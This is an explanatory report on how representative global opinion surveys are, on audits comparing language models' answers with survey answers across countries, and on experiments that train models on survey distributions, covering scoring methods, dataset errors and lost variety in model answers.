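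The ranking also depends on the grouping. The World Values Survey scores 0.85 and Global Dialogues 0.63 when people are grouped only by urban or rural residence, and 0.83 and 0.71 when they are grouped only by age. People who answer surveys online are disproportionately urban, and correcting for this reduces the average effective sample size of Global Dialogues to 96 when the groups combine country with urban or rural residence.

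The World Values Survey has an effective sample size of 5,695, 30 times the other survey's 189. For a result near 50%, the margins of error are 1.3 and 7.1 points respectively. Each margin applies only to the kinds of people that survey reached.

### Interviews that match no group

The published figures contain a sign that something went wrong in the calculation. Hadfield's full formula for the effective sample size is

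$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N f}{d}$$

where *f* is the share of respondents who belong to a group that also appears in the population figures. The design effect for the World Values Survey is 2.71, so an effective size of 5,695 out of 57,600 interviews implies that *f* is about 0.27. In other words, nearly three-quarters of the respondents matched no group in the population figures. The estimate is rough because the inputs are averages over waves, but a similar calculation from the average precision gives 0.23. The implied share is 0.53 for Global Dialogues and 0.61 for Afrobarometer.

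The paper's figures for "precision retained" do not include this loss. The paper reports that the World Values Survey keeps 43% of its precision, but 5,695 is 10% of 57,600. For Global Dialogues, the reported figure is 34% and the corresponding share is 18%.

Some respondents may not match a population group because they did not give their age. A more worrying possibility is that the survey and the population figures use different labels for the same people. For example, the United Nations writes "Republic of Korea" and "Viet Nam", where a survey file may have "South Korea" and "Vietnam". Countries missing from the survey cannot explain the low match, because the unmatched respondents all come from countries that were surveyed. The United Nations figures also omit few places, since they cover 237 countries and areas.

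Hadfield's published pseudocode merges the two lists of groups and fills any gap with zero. A label that doesn't match would therefore create two groups, one with respondents but no population and the other with a population but no respondents. If this happened to the second group in the earlier example, the differences would be 20, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the index would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the survey had interviewed the same people.

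Adding gender and age to the country grouping lowers the index by 15% for Pew, 16% for Afrobarometer and 9% for Latinobarómetro. For the World Values Survey, it lowers the index by more than a third, from 0.31 to 0.20; a 15% drop would have left it at about 0.26. A real shortage of some ages or of one gender is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because the survey scores 0.83 on age and 0.98 on gender.

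The labels may not be the cause, because the software includes a program for loading World Values Survey data that should translate them, and the effective sample sizes could also contain an error. Still, 0.20 may well be too low, and the gap between it and 0.34 isn't reliable until someone checks how many interviews matched.

The calculation used only 9,144 interviews from the first wave of the World Values Survey, about a third fewer than in the file listed by IHSN. The seventh wave has a similar shortfall of about 34,000 interviews compared with GESIS's file. The late addition of India and Uzbekistan cannot explain this gap, because two national samples total only about 3,000 interviews. Hadfield mentions no separate population figures for the older waves, so the calculation seems to have compared people interviewed in the early 1980s with the population of 2023.

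### Equal samples for unequal populations

Even with perfect matching, the World Values Survey would score poorly because its samples are about as large in small countries as in large ones. A rough calculation for wave 7 suggests that these similar sample sizes contribute more to the low scores than limited country coverage, which is Hadfield's explanation.

If each of the 66 countries and territories supplied the same number of interviews, each would make up 1.5% of the sample. India, with about 18% of the world's population, would be underrepresented by more than 16 percentage points. Adding up the smaller of each country's sample share and population share gives an index of about 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Dividing the interviews among the same countries in proportion to population would raise the index to 0.80, because about 80% of the world's people live in them. Missing countries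 therefore lower the index by 0.20, and equal sample sizes lower it by another 0.42.

Pew's result supports this, since its index by country is only 0.56 even though every country in the comparison took part. The Collective Intelligence Project explains that Pew gives India and Singapore equal representation.

Equal samples also make the index a poor guide to coverage gaps. In the wave 7 calculation, removing India would lower the score by only about one point, because India supplies so few of the interviews. Yet without any Indian respondents, an analyst could not correct for India's underrepresentation by weighting. A survey could also raise its score by covering fewer countries. Removing Andorra, for example, would raise it slightly, because Andorra's interviews would no longer take up 1.5% of the sample.

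Whether the survey deserves the lower score depends on its purpose. National teams designed their samples to describe each country separately, and similar sample sizes make sense for that purpose. *Survey Based Cross Country Comparisons Where Countries Vary in Sample Design* (2017) recommends a common effective sample size for surveys that cover many topics. If wave 7's 97,220 interviews had been divided in proportion to population, Lebanon would have had about 80 instead of 1,200, and Andorra would have had one. Lebanon's margin of error would have risen from about 3 percentage points to 11.

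A low global index caused by equal sample sizes across countries matters when a developer pools the answers and treats the result as the opinion of humanity. Without population weights, Andorra would have roughly as much influence as India. The low index is not a problem for most value audits, because they compare a model with one country at a time, as Durmus and colleagues did.

Pooling is common in survey research too. ReStore's *About this Resource* notes that national samples tend to be similar in size whatever the country's population, so analysts need population weights. Kish observed that researchers had mostly combined surveys without a theoretical framework, and often poorly.

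The World Values Survey includes the necessary weight in its data. In IHSN's copy of the Chilean file, each of the 1,000 respondents has a population weight of 18,730, for a total of about 18.7 million, Chile's population. The loss of precision from this kind of weighting is acceptable. Pew's design effect by country is 2.5, so its 41,483 interviews are equivalent to about 16,600 for estimating opinion across all 35 countries combined.

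Survey organisations disagree about how to weight countries by default. The European Social Survey (2023) recommends using a weight that accounts for population size for every analysis. AmericasBarometer (2025) normally weights every national survey equally by scaling each to 1,500 respondents. The choice depends on whether people or countries should count equally, which is an ethical question.

Hadfield also offers a compromise, the Strategic Representativeness Index, which replaces each population share with a target based on its square root. India has about 400 times as many people as Uruguay, so India's target would be 20 times as many interviews as Uruguay's. In the fifth wave of Global Dialogues, using these targets lowered the score by country from 0.59 to 0.51 but raised the score by continent from 0.77 to 0.84. The Collective Intelligence Project's software guide uses the same name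 for a weighted average of the original index (70%) and the diversity score (30%), so two scores with this name may not be comparable.

### How evenly people respond

An older measure, the R-indicator, looks at the process that produced the sample. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, wanted an alternative to the response rate, which is a poor guide to bias. Their measure depends on how much the probability of responding varies between people:

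$$R = 1 - 2S(\rho)$$

Here *ρ* is the probability that a selected person responds, and *S* is its standard deviation across the population. If everyone is equally likely to respond, *R* is 1, even if the response rate is only 20%. If half the population has a 50% chance of responding and the other half has a 70% chance, *S* is 0.10 and *R* is 0.80.

Schouten and colleagues tested the measure on a 1998 Dutch survey of living conditions that sampled almost 40,000 people. They knew from official registers who in the sample received a social allowance and who had a parent born abroad, even for people who never responded.

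| | After one month | After two months | Everyone selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 47.2% | 59.7% | |
| Receiving a social allowance | 10.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| At least one parent born abroad | 12.9% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The second month of fieldwork raised the response rate by 12.5 points but made the respondents slightly less like the full sample. The R-indicator also fell as interviewers made more attempts to contact people. The extra effort seems to have brought in more of the groups that were already responding well.

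The R-indicator and Hadfield's index can rank two surveys in opposite orders. In the survey with response rates of 50% and 70%, the two halves of the population make up 42% and 58% of respondents, so Hadfield's index is 0.92. In a second survey with response rates of 5% and 15%, they make up 25% and 75%, and the index is 0.75. But *R* is higher for the second survey, at 0.90 compared with 0.80 for the first. Low response rates can't differ much in absolute terms, so *R* can be high even when one group is three times as likely to respond as another. Comparing *R* between surveys with very different response rates is therefore risky.

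The R-indicator also requires information about people who did not respond, which Dutch researchers can get from registers but teams in many countries cannot. Bianchi, Shlomo and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information*, developed a version that uses population tables instead and evaluated it with census data and the Dutch Health Survey. For a survey of volunteers, the probability of responding is undefined because nobody selected a sample, but researchers can still calculate Hadfield's index.

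In its original form, the R-indicator compares respondents with the people a survey selected, so it cannot detect a coverage gap. If all the selected Lebanese households had been equally likely to take part, *R* would have been 1 even though 67,000 unlisted households were missing. Hadfield's index would not have detected their absence either, unless it changed the sample's mix of ages, genders, religions or urban and rural residents.

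## Audits of language models against survey answers

Gaps in a survey carry over into any audit that uses its answers. Many value audits still rely on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset Durmus and colleagues assembled in 2023. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Most are about politics and policy or about particular regions and countries. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls the dataset the "canonical" source of national opinion distributions.

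### The similarity score

Durmus and colleagues scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two opinion distributions by way of their average. The calculation measures how far each distribution lies from that average, takes the mean of the two results, and then takes the square root. If a model gives option *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and a share *q*ᵢ of a country's respondents chose it, the distance is

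$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose a question has two options. The model gives them 90% and 10%, while the country's respondents split evenly. The average of the two distributions is 70% and 30%. The model's distribution lies 0.168 from this average and the country's lies 0.126 from it, so the mean of the two distances is 0.147. Subtracting its square root, 0.38, from 1 gives a similarity of 0.62.

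Other audits use different measures, so their scores are not comparable. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) omits the square root and would give 0.85 for the same pair of distributions. The Wasserstein-based score that Liu and colleagues use would give 0.60.

On some questions, no single answer could match every country. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of drinking alcohol, which 95% of Pakistani respondents but 6% of Japanese respondents considered morally unacceptable. The similarity between the two countries' answers is about 0.15.

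### The 2023 experiments

Durmus and colleagues ran three experiments on one Anthropic model. In the first, they asked it the survey questions in English without naming a country, and its answers leaned towards mainly Western opinion. They thought this probably came from the training, because most of the text was in English and most of the people who rated the model's answers were North Americans.

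In the second experiment, researchers asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers generally moved towards the given country's opinions, but sometimes moved away. For example, the model mostly agreed by default that most people are better off in a free market, as did a majority of Turkish respondents. But it mostly disagreed when asked how a Turkish person would answer.

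The third experiment translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish and changed nothing else. The model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because native speakers rated samples of the model's translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

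This was one model from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The dataset and the scoring method have lasted longer.

### Countries that answered different questions

GlobalOpinionQA compares a model with a country only on the questions that pollsters asked there. Suppose two countries hold the same opinions, and a model's similarity to those opinions is 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on four questions. If pollsters asked all four questions in one country, the model's average similarity to it is 0.70. If they asked only the first two in the other, the average there is 0.90. The model would look much closer to the second country, though only the questionnaires differ.

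The dataset has many such gaps. Six of the first 19 questions in the published file, *llm global opinions*, were asked in only one country. For example, Swedes were asked about their Moderate Party, and Hungarians were asked how Viktor Orbán was handling refugees. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version with 2,088 questions and 28,763 sets of national answers, an average of about 14 countries per question.

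Some countries have far more survey questions than others. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) used 1,044 GlobalOpinionQA entries for Nigeria, 890 for Mexico and 319 for Thailand, but only 212 for Czechia. A difference in how closely a model matches Nigerian and Czech answers can therefore come partly from the difference in questions.

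Researchers can avoid this problem by using only shared questions. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) took the country with the most answers in each of seven regions and kept only the questions that all seven countries had answered. It tested nine openly available models before and after preference tuning, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Before tuning, every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and tuning reversed the order. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

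This is better evidence of a Western tilt than the original scores, because differences in the questions cannot explain it. But the method favours countries with plenty of data, so the least surveyed countries drop out of the comparison. The result also differs from that of Durmus and colleagues, who found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

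### Several labels for one country

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) gives 138 as the number of countries in GlobalOpinionQA. That seems to be the number of labels in the file, and some countries have more than one label. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) describes the labels simply as country names.

India has three labels: "Current national sample", "Old national sample" and "Non-national sample". The last is for surveys that did not represent the whole country, often because they concentrated on cities. At least 14 other countries have both an ordinary label and a non-national one:

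- **Africa:** Egypt, Mali, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa
- **Asia:** Bangladesh, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam
- **Latin America:** Bolivia, Brazil and Venezuela

These account for at least 16 extra labels, which leaves at most 122 countries and territories. The true number is probably lower, because Pew's questions use "Czech Rep." where *Specializing Large Language Models* uses "Czechia".

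Because India has three labels, an average over all labels counts it three times. A researcher who uses only one label loses the questions stored under the others. *Group Preference Optimization* did this by using only the label for India's current national sample.

The non-national labels also make coverage look better than it is. Angola has never taken part in the World Values Survey but appears in the file as a non-national sample. All the countries with non-national labels are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the weaker samples come from the regions that surveys already cover least.

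### Errors in the answers themselves

The file is inconsistent in how it records people who gave no answer. On a question about air pollution, 13% of the current Indian sample are listed as "don't know" or refused. In the old Indian sample the figure is zero, and the shares for the other answers seem to have been scaled up to total 100%.

Including non-answers in the survey file has a large effect on the similarity score. If a model matched the current Indian sample perfectly among people who gave an opinion but never chose "don't know", its similarity to India on that question would be 0.74. It would score 1 if the file left out the non-answers. Countries where more people decline to answer can therefore look more distant from a model for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

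Another entry mixes up answers to four questions. The printed question is whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but only 5 of the 19 countries listed have answers to it: China, Greece, Hungary, India and Poland. The figures for the United States are from a question about solving problems with other countries. The figures for the other 13 countries combine answers to two more questions, one about the coronavirus and one about foreign policy.

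If a model answered the question as printed, its answers would barely overlap with the Australian figures and it would score close to zero. One such error hardly matters for a country with a thousand questions, but it matters more for one with two hundred. This entry is among the first 19 in the file, so there may be others like it.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits use more models and usually ask them the same questions for every country. Some test a model's default answers, while others test how well it can predict a population's answers when the prompt describes that population. For example, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to recall a country's social norms and then estimate how acceptable its people find a type of behaviour.

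| Audit | Human answers | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | World Values Survey, 66 countries, 144 questions | Default answers, and steering by language or country | Models match a few countries well and most others less well |
| Jian and colleagues | World Values Survey, 59 countries | Prediction | Models predict richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately |
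| Mohammadi and colleagues | World Values Survey, 55 countries, 19 topics; Pew, 39 countries, 8 topics | Prediction | Correlation of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere |
| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* | World Values Survey, 13 pairs of a language and a country, 101 questions | Four ways of wording a prompt | Naming a country helps more than changing the language |
| *People Are Not Just Their Countries* | European Social Survey, 30 countries, 47 questions | Default answers | Models are closer to richer and better-educated people |

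In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, but no model matched every country well. A model's country of origin does not determine whose opinions it resembles. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States, followed by Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. Egypt was last, just below Myanmar, Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China.

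Liu and colleagues also compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions common to all three, and found the closest match with the most recent wave. This suggests that models reflect current opinion more than opinion in the 2000s. But the set of participating countries changed between waves, so a comparison over time is only reliable if it uses the same countries throughout.

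The most recent models in these audits are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in the European study. That study asked ten models each question 20 times and used each model's most common answer. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, and GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest, 0.581, so newer models are not necessarily closer to public opinion.

### Prompting in other languages

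The audits have produced conflicting results on whether asking a question in a country's own language brings a model's answers closer to those of the country's people. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages in ten countries and found an improvement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across models rose from 0.812 with English prompts to 0.837 with Chinese ones, and for Germany, it rose from 0.841 with English prompts to 0.861 with German ones. Telling the model in English to answer as someone from the country had almost exactly the same effect, and doing both worked better than either alone.

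*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* found almost no benefit from changing the language. The table shows how much closer each model's answers were to the survey answers, compared with its default answers in English. Negative figures mean they were further away.

| Model | Local language only | Prediction for a person from the country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
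| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.034 |

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations and asked for percentages, so a model could express a small change of emphasis. They also compared the answers with those of a single country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* compared a model's answers to a language-only prompt with those of everyone interviewed in that language, so answers in Spanish had to match people from several countries at once. Jian and colleagues' result falls between these two. Prompts in the local language generally improved accuracy, but the effect depended on the model.

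In all of these studies, researchers could test only languages in which the survey had interviewed people. The 13 pairs in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* include French, but only for Canada. None of the four sub-Saharan countries in the seventh wave is mainly French-speaking, so the survey has little data on French speakers in that region. The Indian pair covers only people interviewed in Hindi, and the Kenyan pair only people interviewed in English, who are probably better educated than Kenyans in general.

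Naming a country helped most on religion, gender roles and work, and less on trust in institutions and on democracy. People may hide their opinions on the last two subjects from interviewers, so some of the remaining distance could come from the survey rather than the model.

### How audits treat missing answers

Mohammadi and colleagues placed survey answers on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable) and counted every missing answer as 0. They reasoned that people without an opinion should not shift the result in either direction. But adding zeros moves a country's average towards 0.

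Suppose missing answers are scored as 0, or neutral, and the people who answer a question about homosexuality average −0.8 in each of two countries. If everyone in the first country answers, its score is −0.8. If a quarter of people in the second refuse, its score is −0.6, and the country looks more tolerant because more of its people refused to answer. If a national team had dropped the question, the same rule would record the whole country as neutral.

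This could explain some of the gap between the correlations of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, if refusals are more common outside the West. Leaving out the missing answers would be safer, although it assumes people who refuse have the same opinions as those who answer.

Models also refuse to answer some questions. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting*, Gemini had the largest improvement, 0.075, but gave a usable answer in only 79% of cases. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.073 and answered in 97%. If unanswered questions counted as no improvement, Gemini's figure would fall to 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071, putting GPT-5.4 ahead.

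In the European study, refusal rates ranged from under 1% for Mistral Large to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all the models fairly, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were controversial or concerned particular institutions, and four were also among the questions people most often left unanswered. The comparison therefore covers milder subjects than the full survey did.

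*Specializing Large Language Models* left out World Values Survey countries with 1,000 or fewer respondents. Small samples call for caution because chance differences lower the score of even a perfect model. If a population is evenly split, a survey of 25 people could easily find a split of 60% to 40%. A model that correctly gave 50% to each option would have a similarity of only 0.91 to that sample. With 1,200 respondents, a typical sampling error would lower its score to about 0.99.

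Requiring more than 1,000 respondents per country is strict, since the World Values Survey accepts effective samples of 1,000 from small countries. The rule would exclude Chile, whose file has exactly 1,000 respondents. A sample of 1,000 is only slightly less precise than one of 1,200, so dropping the smaller sample creates a coverage gap for little gain in accuracy.

### What national averages hide

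Most audits compare a model with a country's average. Suppose half of a country agrees with a statement by 90% to 10% and the other half disagrees by the same margin, so the national result is an even split. A model that also splits evenly gets a perfect similarity score of 1 for the country but only 0.62 for each half. A model that matches one half exactly would score 0.62 for the country and 1 for that half.

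*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with groups inside the United States. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls and the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, religion, income and party. The paper uses Pew's survey weights and compares refusals separately from opinions.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Pew survey answers from the US public and 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any model was. Models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one gave Joe Biden an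 approval rating above 99%. All nine were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

A high score for the United States therefore does not mean that a model represents Americans in general. The national figure alone does not show that the match is worse for older or widowed people.

The European study found similar differences with newer models. It compared each model with 50,116 individual respondents and examined 15 social characteristics. Education, income, occupation and religion mattered most. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in scores as all 15 characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. National audits therefore capture part of the variation but miss an equally large part.

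Jian and colleagues instead divided their 59 countries into 2,420 groups by characteristics such as gender, age, education and income, scored each group, and then averaged the group scores within each country. Small groups count as much as large ones in this average, so a good result for a majority is less likely to mask a poor result for a minority. However, the smallest groups also have the least reliable survey answers.

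Even these detailed audits can cover only the groups that the survey reached and recorded. The European Social Survey covers private households, so the European study could not include homeless people or prisoners.

### Whether models are closest to Western publics

Language models are closest to Western publics on the original GlobalOpinionQA scores and in audits that use other models, surveys and scoring methods. The GlobalOpinionQA scores alone would leave this finding in doubt, because different countries answered different questions, but the other audits compare countries on a common set of questions. Within Europe, models are also closer to people in the more Western countries.

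The largest differences are also too big for ordinary coverage gaps to explain. DeepSeek-R1's score for Egypt was 0.112 below its score for the United States. As in the Myanmar example, missing areas can shift the score by no more than their share of the population. If the survey's Egyptian sample missed as few people as Gallup's, the missing people could account for at most 0.02 of the difference. Underrepresentation of less-educated people could add to this, but to explain the rest, it would have to be severe and their opinions extreme.

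Problems with the questions are harder to rule out. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites earlier research showing that value scales from the World Values Survey are not reliably comparable outside rich democracies. Egypt's score could therefore be low partly because people there understood the questions differently. Egyptian respondents may also have been less open about politics than American respondents.

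The pattern is only roughly "Western", since Chile and Mongolia ranked above Canada. This may be partly because a country whose opinions are close to the average of all countries will get a fairly high score from any model that gives middling answers.

To allow for this, Liu and colleagues compared each country's score with how well the average human answer matched that country's answers. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as expected, some other developed countries better than expected, and most countries, including Chile and Mongolia, worse than expected. The adjustment makes the tilt towards rich countries clearer.

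The average itself is less secure, because it depends on whether countries or people count equally. Weighting by population would give India and China more than 40% of the total weight and move the average towards Indian and Chinese opinion. Some countries could then change from a worse match than expected to a better one.

Exact rankings are also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Chile differed by only 0.002, so their order could reverse if either sample missed 1% of the population.

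The audits provide no direct evidence about countries without survey answers, such as DR Congo, Sudan and Afghanistan. Jian and colleagues found lower accuracy for countries with less wealth and technology, which suggests that models would do worse for these unsurveyed countries. The models' training data may also include published World Values Survey results, which could improve predictions for surveyed countries but not for unsurveyed ones.

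If so, the audits understate global inequality. Jian and colleagues measure inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the country scores by their mean, so a lower figure means a more equal model. Suppose four surveyed countries score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which gives an inequality figure of 0.067. If two absent countries would each have scored 0.6, the figure for all six would be 0.117, about 75% higher.

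## Experiments in steering models with survey data

When a model matches a country's opinions poorly, researchers can train it on that country's survey answers. Some also hope that a model trained on many countries could predict opinion in places that have not been surveyed, but the evidence for this second use is much weaker. Even for surveyed countries, the trained models tend to leave out minority opinions.

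### How training on survey answers works

The training data in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* pair a country and a survey question with the percentage of respondents who gave each answer. In Andorra, for example, 15.16% of respondents were very interested in politics, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all.

For each entry, the researchers give the model the country, the question and the lettered options. They record the probability the model gives to each letter and rescale these probabilities to add up to one. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of respondents who chose it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

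$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suppose the model starts by giving the four answer options probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% for Andorra, a divergence of 0.17 from the survey. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It pushes the model's score for each option up or down in proportion to the survey share minus the model's probability, which is about +5, −21, −2 and +18 percentage points. If the model gives 13%, 36%, 29% and 22% after this adjustment, the divergence falls to 0.015.

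The program repeats this for every entry and reduces the total. A country without survey answers, such as DR Congo in the World Values Survey, has no entries, so it adds nothing to the total. The model's answers about DR Congo still change during training, because the model uses the same weights for every country. But the total doesn't depend on whether those answers become more or less accurate.

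Some researchers train models on single answers instead of percentages. Czolgowski and Iyasele used the most common answer in each demographic group, so a group split 51% to 49% produced the same training answer as a unanimous one.

### Countries held out of training

Researchers can test whether training helps with unfamiliar countries by leaving some surveyed countries out of the training data and comparing the model's predictions with the real answers. *Specializing Large Language Models* trained seven models on data from 46 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. It held out all eight African countries in the wave, 11 countries with a medium GDP (Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups), and a block of questions.

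The table shows results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B Instruct. A score of 1 is a perfect match. As a control, the researchers also tested the trained model with the wrong country named in the prompt.

| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
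| Medium-GDP countries, questions used in training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Countries used in training, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

The model improved on African countries even though it had trained on no survey answers from the continent. About three-quarters of that improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what the model learned was how people in general answer these questions. Across all seven models, naming the right country instead of a random one raised the average score by only 0.015 to 0.037.

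The last row supports the same conclusion. On new questions, the model did no better for countries it had trained on than for African countries it had not. This may mean that the model generalizes well to unfamiliar countries, or equally that it learned little about the familiar ones.

This model also started with unusually low scores. The version of Llama 3 without instruction training started at an average of 0.765 and rose to 0.812, a much smaller gain. After training, the models' answers still varied less from country to country than people's do, and the paper cautions against using them to simulate surveys. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

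*Group Preference Optimization* adds a small network that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples of its answers. In tests on 14 countries, it beat the best alternative by 8.4% on average. The method seems well suited to populations with little data because it needs answers to only a few questions, though someone must still put those questions to a representative sample. Each example gives the percentage of the whole group that chose each answer.

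### Better matches with less variety

*Aligned but Flattened* trained six models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries and tested them on 80 others per country. Agreement with the human answers rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But diversity, measured as how far answers differed between simulated people from different countries, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real respondents.

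Some of that difference is harmless, because the human figure includes disagreements between individuals that no demographic description could predict. Even a model that gave the best single guess for each person would score below 37.9. But the models' answers varied much less than this would explain. On average, they used between one and two different answers per question, while people used 3.6.

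One question, which Lebanese respondents answered in 2018, was how much people trust those of another nationality. In the human comparison group, 53.8% chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The paper interprets this as a retreat to a middle option close to most people's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half the group chose "trust somewhat", which makes it closer to the group's answers on average than any other option.

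The researchers repeated the training without American and Australian respondents, and diversity stayed just as low. For one simulated Nigerian they followed, every model family became less accurate after training. In the Qwen models, agreement fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured variety within countries instead. She trained Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 answers from 12 countries and tested it on six new questions. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including their religion, trust in others and general values. The share of exact matches rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%.

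The table compares the spread (standard deviation) of the model's answers with that of human answers. At 100%, the two would be equal.

| Country | Exact matches | Human spread retained |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| China | 53.9% | 60% |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 28% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |

An audit based only on exact matches would rank Nigeria well above the United States, although the model predicted the same answers for almost all Nigerians. It predicted that all 1,544 respondents would call it "never justifiable" for a man to beat his wife. Kenyans' actual answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

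Rewarding exact matches encourages this. If 60% of a group choose one answer and 40% another, a model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as people do is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Ziaei also rewarded a smaller model in proportion to each answer's popularity. Always giving the most popular answer still earned the most reward, and the spread fell to 21%.

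A single best guess must lose some variety because a short description cannot explain all of a person's opinions. Ziaei estimated that an ideal guesser would keep about 31% of the spread on average. Guesses for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that. All three countries were in the training data, so a lack of survey answers does not directly explain the shortfall. The original Llama model did not show the difference between Western and other countries. The difference appeared when developers first trained the model to follow instructions, and survey training then widened it.

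Attempts to restore the lost variety have had limited success. Making the model choose its answers more randomly changed almost nothing, but sending 5% of the questions to a different model raised the Nigerian figure from 13% to 36% on held-out data.

Steering can also improve one population's results at another's expense, as it did when Czolgowski and Iyasele moved Bielik's largest errors from Americans to elderly Chinese people. They trained the model on five American groups and tested it on a question about the importance of God. Across the 58 groups they had not targeted, the average change in misalignment was not statistically significant, but misalignment rose 50.2% for Chinese groups and fell 10.4% for Slovak ones. The damage tended to be greater for countries whose religiosity was further from that of Americans, which suggests that an unsurveyed society unlike those in the training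 data would be at particular risk.

The researchers used Slovak respondents as the closest available match for Poles because the seventh wave of the World Values Survey has no Polish data. This coverage gap prevented a direct test of whether a Polish model resembles Poles.

### Filling gaps with multilevel regression

Survey researchers had a method for estimating opinion in thinly sampled places long before language models. According to *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026), multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is now the main way to estimate opinion in small areas such as American states or British constituencies. MRP uses a survey to predict how each type of person would answer, then averages the predictions, weighted by how many people of each type live in the area.

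Suppose researchers want to know support for a policy in one district. The first step gives the predictions in the third column, and a census gives the population shares.

| Type of person | Share of district | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, finished school | 30% | 70% |
| Younger, did not finish school | 20% | 50% |
| Older, finished school | 10% | 50% |
| Older, did not finish school | 40% | 20% |

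If *π*ⱼ is the share of type *j* and *y*ⱼ is its predicted support, the estimate is

$$\theta = \sum_j \pi_j y_j$$

which is 21 + 10 + 5 + 8, or 44%. Ordinary weighting would rely on the few people interviewed in the district, perhaps with no older graduates among them. MRP borrows information about them from similar people elsewhere.

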